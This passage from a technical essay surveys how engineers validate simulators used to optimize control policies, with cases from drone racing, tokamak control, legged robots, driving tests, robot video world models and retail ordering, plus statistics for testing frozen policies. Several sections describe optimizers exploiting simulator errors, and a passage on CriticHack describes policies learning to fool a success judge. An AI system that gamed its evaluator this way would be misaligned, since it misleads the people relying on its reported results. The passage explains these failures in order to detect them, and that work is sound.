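Because the simulator never changes, a new trial can't make it less accurate elsewhere. However, the optimizer can exploit errors in the second model by choosing a gait that this model wrongly rates as reliable. It may also miss a good gait that the simulator models poorly, though engineers who need only one working gait can often accept that.

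### Residuals from fifty seconds of flight

Engineers corrected the simulator used to train Swift, a drone-racing system described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Swift flew against three human champions on a course of seven gates. The engineers optimized its policy to move quickly through the gates and keep the next gate in the camera's view. Training took 50 minutes and covered 100 million simulated steps.

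The simulator modeled both the forces on the drone and its sensors inaccurately. At high speed, motion blur makes the drone lose track of visual features, and its estimate of its own position drifts. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the optimized policy on the course for three full runs, totaling about 50 seconds, while an external camera system recorded the drone's true position. They then fitted two corrections to the simulator. The first used Gaussian processes to generate realistic errors in the position, velocity and orientation estimates. The second added the average error at the five most similar recorded moments to the simulated acceleration.

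That average is reasonable near the recorded flights, but in an unfamiliar state the five most similar moments may be very different from the current one, and the method still returns their average. This matters less on a fixed course, because the gates force every fast policy through much the same places, but it would matter more on a new course.

Kaufmann and colleagues also show how much a fast policy can depend on an idealized simulator. They computed a time-optimal path and had a controller follow it. With perfect sensing and simple dynamics, the controller had the best lap time of the methods they compared. When they added realistic sensor errors or more accurate aerodynamics, still in simulation, it couldn't complete a single lap.

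Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest race time. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate. It also flew 483 recorded laps on the course in a week, a much larger hardware test than most such studies have.

Unusually, Kaufmann and colleagues also examined a second round. They flew the corrected policy, this time with only onboard sensors, then fitted new residuals to those flights and fine-tuned the policy again. The policies from the two rounds differed by 0.02 seconds in lap time (standard deviation 0.02) and by 0.09 meters in distance from the gate centers (standard deviation 0.08). Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that further rounds make a negligible difference.

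This is the best evidence among these cases that the optimizer's choice can settle, but it has two limitations. The comparison between policies took place in simulation, so the figures show that the optimizer's choice had almost stopped changing, not that the simulator scored the final choice correctly. The second policy also started from the first, and fine-tuning lasted only a fifth as long as the original training. An optimizer that starts near its old answer and trains briefly will usually end up nearby, even if the simulator contains an error it could exploit farther away.

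### Keeping a plasma out of poorly modeled states

A tokamak confines a hot plasma with magnetic coils, and losing control of the plasma ends the experiment. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) optimized policies that set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second to hold the plasma in a chosen shape. Their simulator was generally accurate, but they knew of regions where it described the plasma poorly.

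To keep the optimizer out of those regions, they used penalties and ended any simulated run that entered one. MOReL similarly ends runs where its simulator is uncertain, but here experts set the boundary. They also used data from earlier experiments to help choose how widely to vary uncertain properties, such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, during training.

Degrave and colleagues then ran the policies on the tokamak without adjusting the trained networks. In the first demonstration, the plasma's boundary had a root-mean-square error of 0.75 centimeters, below the 2 centimeters the team had considered reasonable. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the planned 200 milliseconds.

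These policies needed no refitting because the experts already knew where the simulator was unreliable. This method does not protect against a faulty region that nobody has identified. Because the stopping conditions applied only in simulation, these experiments also lack the guarantee an invariance proof would give.

### Exploring before the optimizer chooses

More recent work on legged robots collects data to estimate the simulator's parameters before optimizing a policy for the final task. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a four-legged robot carrying a 4.7-kilogram load, about a third of the robot's weight. The researchers wanted it to jump a set distance, turn 135 degrees in the air, and follow commands for speed and body tilt.

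They first recorded the robot performing hand-designed motions and running existing policies. They then replayed the recorded controls in many simulators with different masses, centers of mass and resistance to rotation, and kept the values that best reproduced the motion. They also fitted a limit on motor torque,

real torque = κ × tanh(commanded torque / κ).

For small commands the two torques are nearly equal, but with κ = 25 a command of 25 yields only about 19. A simulator without this limit overestimates the robot's strength in the high-torque motions that jumping requires.

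For the second fit, an optimizer chose a new sequence of commands for a walking policy to make the data as informative as possible. If θ is the list of parameters and f the simulator's prediction, the information in a run is approximately

F = (1/σ²) × sum over steps of (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ,

where σ² is the noise variance. A motion contributes a lot if changing a parameter would noticeably change the predicted next state. Standing still gives no information about resistance to turning, for instance, while a quick turn gives plenty. The optimizer minimized the trace of F⁻¹, which approximates a lower limit on the total variance of unbiased parameter estimates. The calculation uses the simulator from the first fit, so like the sensitivity methods for planning validation tests, it can't direct the robot toward an effect that has no parameter.

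The table gives the real robot's error on each task, relative to a policy trained in the original simulator with the load added. Wide randomization, an alternative to refitting, trains the policy on roughly twice the usual range of physical parameters.

| Task | Wide randomization | After first fit | After second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
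| Speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The second fit improved every task. To test whether the extra data alone explained the improvement, Sobanbabu and colleagues also ran a second stage with random commands. The chosen commands led to a smaller error in jumping distance than the random ones did, 3.6 centimeters. Dann and colleagues made no such comparison in their experiment on simulated bodies.

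Performance improved even though some of the fitted parameters were wrong. With a 4.7-kilogram load, the fitted mass rose by only 2.44 kilograms, while two of the inertia values rose far more than the load could explain. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect overfitting, or parameters that compensated for one another because the data did not separate their effects.

Such compensation can hide an error until the optimizer finds a new kind of motion. Suppose a 10-kilogram cart has a motor that pushes with 100 newtons, but the simulator's motor pushes with only 80. If engineers fit the mass to recorded accelerations, they get 8 kilograms, and the simulator matches all the calibration data. Now suppose the optimizer finds that the cart can turn around faster by bouncing off a spring. The spring's compression grows with the square root of the mass, so the simulator underestimates the compression by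 about 11%.

Researchers have also trained robot-arm policies specifically to explore, as in the 2024 method ASID. Sobanbabu and colleagues warn that training an exploration policy directly can produce erratic behavior on legged robots, so they chose only the commands given to a policy that could already walk. They also warn that learned residuals may overfit to the motions in the data. Fitted physical parameters are more likely to apply to new motions if they are correct, but as the cart example shows, a good fit does not make them correct.

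### Comparing the number of rounds

These studies count different things as a round, so the comparison is only approximate:

| Case | Real data for the correction | What engineers corrected | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (NFC) | Two seconds per round | Parameters, residual motion and terrain | One per alarm, total not reported |
| Four-legged robot (transferability) | A few trials | A model of where to trust the simulator | No refits of the simulator |
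| Racing drone | About 50 seconds in the first round | Sensor errors and accelerations | Two |
| Tokamak | None from the new policies | Nothing after training | None |
| Four-legged robot with a load | Prepared motions, then chosen commands | Masses, inertia and motor limits | Two, before training the final policies |

Only NFC and the drone study refitted the simulator to data from the policy they were trying to improve, and only the drone study reports how much the policy changed from one round to the next. That study covers only two rounds, so the five cases provide almost no evidence about how the cycle behaves in later rounds. A cycle that improves the simulator quickly in two rounds might keep improving it, or might start to alternate between policies, as the delivery robot did between its two routes.

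The small number of rounds is still encouraging, because 50 seconds of flight data would not have been enough for the drone to race champions if every refit had exposed another severe error. The drone's course and the quadruped's tasks limited what a good policy could do, which may have kept the number of relevant errors small.

### What stopping at success shows

When engineers stop refitting the simulator because the policy does its job, many successful real trials are better evidence that the policy works than any bound calculated from the simulator, but they are not evidence that the next policy will work.

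Stopping at the first success can make the policy look better than it is. Suppose refitting achieves nothing, and every round produces a policy that completes half its laps. If the engineers stop as soon as a policy completes three laps in a row, each round has a one-in-eight chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten rounds succeeds is about 74%. New trials with the chosen policy would reveal the mistake if the engineers ran enough of them and didn't resume refitting whenever one failed.

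Engineers could test whether the simulator stays accurate under further optimization by freezing it after the last refit and training a new policy from random starting values, perhaps with a slightly different reward. They would then run this policy on the machine and compare its real score with the predicted one. If the value gap remained small for several such policies, they would have reason to expect a small gap for similar policies.

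Sobanbabu and colleagues came closest to this test, although their calibration data did not come from the optimized policies. They used one fitted simulator to train policies for four tasks, and all four succeeded. This is better evidence that the simulator can be reused than repeated success on a single racecourse. But their main results are task errors, which a better policy can reduce even if the simulator's predicted score is still wrong.

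Recording the simulator's error on each new policy's data before refitting would also help. A team that runs the policy and records its motion already has the measurements it needs. As in DAgger, an error that stayed high across refits would show that the model class is inadequate, even if one of the policies happened to complete the task.

### Missing failures and trials too dangerous to run

All five cases are published successes, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often refitting works. A team whose robot kept failing after each refit may have changed the hardware, chosen an easier task or published nothing. The failures within successful studies are more informative. For example, NFC failed on 8 of its 27 outdoor laps, but we can't tell from the success rate whether the simulator was still wrong or whether no policy could have finished with a broken axle.

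Researchers also leave out trials they expect to fail. Yu and Liu tied a rock loosely to the robot in some laboratory trials but not outdoors, because they thought it would probably make the course impossible. They acknowledge in *Neural Fidelity Calibration* (2026), a workshop paper on the same method, that their field evidence comes from one type of robot in seven scenarios. Sobanbabu and colleagues ran only the first fit for their humanoid robot, partly because exploring with it would be risky. The robot still followed speed commands with 13% less error, but they could not test whether a second fit would help it as much as it had helped the quadruped.

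Leaving out dangerous states does less harm if the optimizer must avoid them too. Degrave and colleagues built their limits into the training of the final policy. In the legged-robot study, a penalty for falling kept the exploration commands from becoming too aggressive, but the jumping policies trained afterwards had their own rewards, without that penalty. They could enter states that exploration had avoided, where the fitted parameters might no longer work.

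Sometimes engineers can measure a dangerous state without risking the machine, as Foster and colleagues did with scale models in a wind tunnel. Engineers testing a walking robot might use a safety harness or a cheaper copy. Either changes the dynamics somewhat, so they would then have to check how well the measurements apply to the original robot without a harness.

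## Field tests of scenarios and policies chosen in simulation

Engineers can also test a simulator's predictions without refitting it. In targeted validation, they use a search in the simulator to choose cases, run those cases in reality, and count how often the simulated and real outcomes agree. If they search for failures, they learn whether simulated failures also happen in reality. This leaves simulated successes untested, and those are the cases that matter to someone who relies on an optimizer.

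### Driving scenarios on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took scenarios from a simulator to a test track in California. They used Apollo, an open-source driving program, to drive both the real car and a simulated one in a detailed simulation of the track's streets. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other.

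A program drew 1,294 combinations of these three numbers at random and simulated each one, and about 2% were unsafe. The team used plots of the results to pick seven cases to run on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. They left out one group of unsafe cases that their equipment could not easily reproduce. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

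| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The unsafe verdicts held in 5 of 8 runs and the safe verdicts in 14 of 15. If the verdicts were unrelated to what happened on the track and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The search also saved effort. If 2% of cases were unsafe on the track too, random testing would need about 50 runs to find one.

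The agreement was much weaker for distances than for verdicts. In one case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 meters in one run and stayed more than 5.7 meters away in the other two. When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs with the measured timings, the simulated paths still differed substantially from the real ones. They concluded that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

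For an optimizer, a false "safe" verdict is the dangerous error. In the track runs, one of the 15 cases with a safe verdict was actually unsafe. If that rate held across the 98% of simulated cases with a safe verdict, missed failures would make up about 6.5% of all cases. Correctly predicted failures would make up only 1.25%, so the simulator would miss about five out of six real failures. This probably overstates the problem, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones. But a search for simulated failures will never select the missed failures, so engineers also need to run a random sample of the cases with a safe verdict on the track.

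The driving program stayed the same throughout this experiment. If somebody had optimized it to pass in this simulator, the search would have favored versions that the simulator wrongly judged safe, and the figure of 14 out of 15 would no longer apply.

Engineers who compare whole recordings instead of verdicts also need a criterion for agreement. In *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models*, Su, McCarty and colleagues (2022) tested several criteria on simulated missile flights, where they knew which flights came from the same scenario. The approved criterion accepts a flight if more than 90% of its measurements lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for the comparison flights. It reliably separated two similar scenarios by height and vertical speed, but often failed to separate them by distance over the ground. An engineer who compared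 only ground distance could therefore have approved a simulation of the wrong scenario.

### Simulation in the approval of automated vehicles

Regulators also have to judge whether simulators are credible when manufacturers submit simulated tests as evidence. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, accepts virtual tests if the manufacturer demonstrates that its simulation tools are credible. Among other things, the manufacturer must compare their results with physical tests and show that the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international work on vehicle regulations, has guidelines that combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in service.

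Neither framework requires a physical run of every simulated scenario, a requirement that would remove most of the benefit of simulating. The value of the evidence therefore depends on which scenarios the manufacturer compares with reality. If it chooses them before tuning its driving software in the simulator, the comparison may miss the scenarios in which the tuned software benefits from the simulator's errors.

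### Robot policies in learned video simulators

Roboticists have recently made many such comparisons for policies that control robot arms. Their simulators are neural networks that generate the images a robot's camera would record after each action. The policy chooses its next action based on the generated images, and a person or another neural network judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

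*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the larger comparisons, with more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. The team tested eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot. On 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then added colored cloths, toys or unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and the simulator correctly predicted which kinds of change would hurt the best policy's performance most.

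*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, and *PiL-World* (2026) reports 0.94. Correlation doesn't measure how far the predictions are from the real rates, so a simulator that overrated every policy by 30 percentage points would still have a perfect correlation of 1. *PiL-World* also reports that predicted and real rates differed by an average of 12 points across three tasks, compared with 63 points for an earlier simulator.

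*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a second measure, which penalizes ranking errors more when the misranked policies differ more in real success. In the version used by the Gemini Robotics Team, each policy's penalty is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and the final score is the average penalty. For example, if three policies really succeed 50%, 60% and 90% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the penalties are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, and the average is 6.7.

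Simulators differ in the direction of their errors. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators tended to make tasks easier than they really were, though the comparison used only five real trials for each task and policy. An optimizer can exploit such optimism, which, according to *VLAW* (2026), arises when successful demonstrations dominate the training data.

Good agreement can also depend on how engineers run the simulator. Video generators refine each prediction in several passes, and using fewer is faster. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies in five simulators. With only two passes, the simulators trained only to reconstruct images reversed the real ranking of two policies, while those trained with an additional objective over time preserved it. Because an optimizer needs many simulated trials, its users may choose the faster setting,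 and they should validate the simulator at that setting.

It also matters whether the policy in the comparison reacts to the simulator's images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, the simulator received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so errors in its images could not affect what the policy did next. During optimization, a policy does react to the generated images, so one wrong image can lead to a different action and further errors.

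Agreement under ordinary conditions may also disappear when conditions change. In one *WorldFailBench* example, moving a basket made a policy fail in the reference environment, but a learned simulator still predicted high success. Simulating contact with objects is a common difficulty. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their simulator preserved the ranking of policies and closely reproduced arm movements, but had trouble producing realistic interactions between the arm and objects.

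The Gemini Robotics Team also used its simulator to look for unsafe behavior by generating scenes with hazards and running a policy in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behavior. It presents them as examples and does not report an agreement rate like the one Fremont and colleagues calculated.

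### Policies optimized inside the simulator

These comparisons mainly involve policies trained elsewhere, which had no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that different uses of a simulator require different evidence. A simulator used to compare existing policies has to rank them correctly. If it is used to optimize new ones, it also has to resist exploitation and stay accurate as the policy's behavior changes. They find that recent work on video simulators rarely reports how exploitable the simulators are.

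A simulator can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it wrongly counts a cup as lifted whenever the gripper touches the handle. Policies trained on demonstrations touch the handle without lifting the cup in 1% of trials, so their predicted success rates are only one percentage point too high and correlate almost perfectly with the real ones. An optimizer then finds a policy that does this in 60% of trials. Its predicted success rate is 95%, but its real success rate is 35%.

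*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar failure in which the simulator predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the method, first compares two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 simulated and 120 real trials for each pair of policy and task. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.97. Optimizing policies in the simulator then raised real success by an average of 16.7 percentage points across six tasks. On a four-stage phone-packaging task, success rose from 30% to 75%. However, the correlation was measured on the policies before this optimization.

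*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) also reports that optimizing a policy with feedback from a learned simulator raised its real-world success rate from 43% to 75% across four tasks. These gains do not show whether the simulator scored the final policies accurately, because it could have predicted 76% or 99% for a policy that reached 75% in reality.

Zhou and colleagues tested their simulator on actions from an exploring policy, running the same actions in a conventional simulator for comparison. On a standard measure of visual difference, the error in the main camera view was 0.206, compared with 0.148 on held-out demonstrations. The two sets of tests may not have been equally difficult, since two rival simulators had smaller errors on the exploring policy's actions than on the demonstrations.

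Engineers can also screen simulated runs before a policy learns from them. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced the procedure from *VLAW*, which alternates between refitting the simulator and improving the policy. Because of a discrepancy in the reproduction, the paper checked simulated runs for predicted progress on the task and for motion consistent with the policy's actions. A run that shows progress but ignores the actions could train the policy to repeat actions that don't work.

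The network that judges success is another source of errors. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a visual judge with a hidden fault in exactly the cases that optimization makes more common. Even if the generated video is accurate, a policy can learn to produce scenes that the judge wrongly scores as successful.

To measure directly how much the optimizer exploits simulator errors, engineers could save the policy at several points during optimization and run each version both in simulation and on the robot. If the predicted success rate keeps rising while the real one levels off or falls, the optimizer is exploiting an error. With 100 real trials per version, the margin of error for each real success rate would be up to about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between the predicted and real rates.

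### Products under the new and old ordering policies

In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) compare a simulator with reality on a much larger scale, at a major retailer. They simulated policies for deciding how much of each product to order. A counterfactual rollout is a simulated run under decisions that nobody made. The simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates how much stock would have arrived and how much would have been left under a different policy.

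The first real deployment was a year-long randomized experiment with about 20,000 products, and the second covered about 100,000 products for three months. When given the recorded demand, the simulator's weekly predictions of the total stock arriving were off by an average of 13% in the first deployment and 12% in the second.

The simulator's accuracy for individual products varied with the quantity being simulated. Wang and colleagues fitted a line through the origin to the real and simulated amounts, so a slope of 1 would mean the simulator had the right scale. In the first deployment, the slope was almost exactly 1 for sales and about 0.9 for inventory, but about 0.7 for both orders and arrivals. Sales depend heavily on the replayed demand, while orders are the policy's own actions. Validating only the sales figures would have missed the poorer match for orders and arrivals. The retailer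 may have adjusted orders for practical reasons that the simulator leaves out, but the study did not establish the cause.

Wang and colleagues also used the randomized experiment to compare policies. They simulated the new policy for every product, including those that had stayed on the old policy in reality. Calibration was better for the products that had really used the new policy. They caution that part of this difference would arise even without any simulator error, so it doesn't by itself show that the simulator was more accurate under the new policy. For example, if the new policy orders 80 units where the old one ordered 100, a perfect simulator of the new policy predicts 80, which doesn't match the recorded 100. They also state that the comparison does not identify what caused the discrepancy.

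A cleaner test would simulate each group under the policy it actually used. If the simulator is still less accurate for one group, its accuracy probably depends on the policy.

The study also checked the simulator's assumption that ordering does not affect demand or delivery times. Both differed slightly between the randomized groups, but by more than chance would explain. The simulator replays both unchanged, so it may become less accurate under a policy that orders very differently.

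Despite these faults, the simulator was useful for forecasting. In the second deployment, a forecasting model trained on simulated runs of the new policy predicted arrivals one week ahead with an average error of 12.7%, compared with 25.6% for the same kind of model trained on real data from earlier policies. In the first deployment, the errors were 13.3% and 15.0%, too close to separate reliably.

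### Testing one frozen policy

If engineers only need to know how often one policy fails, they can test it without relying on the simulator. They stop changing the policy, run it in independent trials under the conditions of use, and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of trials. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−np).

If np exceeds ln 20, or about 3, this probability is below 5%. A policy with no failures in n trials therefore has a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on its failure rate. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. With one failure, it would be about 1.6%.

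This limit requires no coverage constant or bound on the simulator's error. It holds even if the optimizer chose the policy by exploiting the simulator, because the trials measure what the policy does in the field. The policy also determines which states it visits during the trials, so engineers don't need a coverage measure to predict them. The main drawback is the number of trials needed, since demonstrating a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

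The trials must also represent normal use. The 23 track runs with the hesitating pedestrian cannot show how often the car would fail in traffic, because the team chose several of the cases for being dangerous.

### How reusing test data restarts the regress

The 1% limit is wrong if engineers use the same trials to choose the policy. Suppose they test 1,000 candidates in the same 300 situations, and each candidate really fails 2% of the time. Each has a 0.23% chance of passing every trial, but if their results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will pass them all. The engineers would pick that candidate and wrongly conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time.

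A simple remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the candidates. The limit becomes

ln(1,000/0.05)/300 = 9.9/300, or about 3.3%.

This still holds if the candidates' results are related, for example because they all find the same situations difficult. Few teams could run 300,000 trials on a physical machine, but a team might test this many candidates on recorded data or accumulate many over years of using the same test set.

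The correction assumes that the engineers can count the candidates they might have tested. This is harder if each result influences the next candidate. Suppose they try up to ten policies on the same 300 situations and stop at the first one that passes them all. If they learn only that a policy has failed, each failure leads to one predetermined next candidate, so there are ten possible candidates and the limit is about 1.8%. If they also learn how many situations each policy failed, every failed round has 300 possible results, so there are up to 300⁹ possible tenth candidates and the limit rises to about 18%.

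If engineers refit the simulator to the motion recorded in the test, the test trials become calibration data. There are then far too many possible candidate policies for a statistical correction for their number to be useful. The next policy may pass in the 300 tested situations because the refitted simulator is accurate there, and fail in others where it is not. Engineers would need new data to find out, and refitting the simulator to that data would create the same problem again.

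Fresh trials end the regress for the chosen policy. The engineers freeze the policy and test it once on 300 new situations. If it passes them all, the 1% limit applies without a correction for multiple testing, even if they rejected 999 other candidates on the old data. They do not refit the simulator afterwards, so the optimizer cannot move to a new policy.

If the policy fails, the engineers can use the results to improve it, but the next policy needs fresh trials. A policy could still pass by luck, as it could when engineers refit until one completes three laps in a row. If they test ten policies that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 300 trials without failing.

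They can control this risk by halving the permitted error at each attempt, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. With the limit on the failure rate still at 1%, the first policy has to pass about 370 trials, and each later one about 70 more than the one before. The chance of ever accepting a policy that fails more than 1% of the time then stays below 5%, even if the optimizer moves to new states after every refit. However, it is possible that no policy will pass.

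The result applies only to the conditions in the trials. Suppose a delivery robot always fails on wet floors, which occur in 0.1% of its trips. There is a 74% chance that 300 representative trials include no wet floor. The 1% limit is still correct, because the robot fails on only 0.1% of its trips. But if the owner moves it to a building where 20% of trips cross a wet floor, it will fail on at least 20% of its trips there, even though neither the policy nor the simulator has changed.
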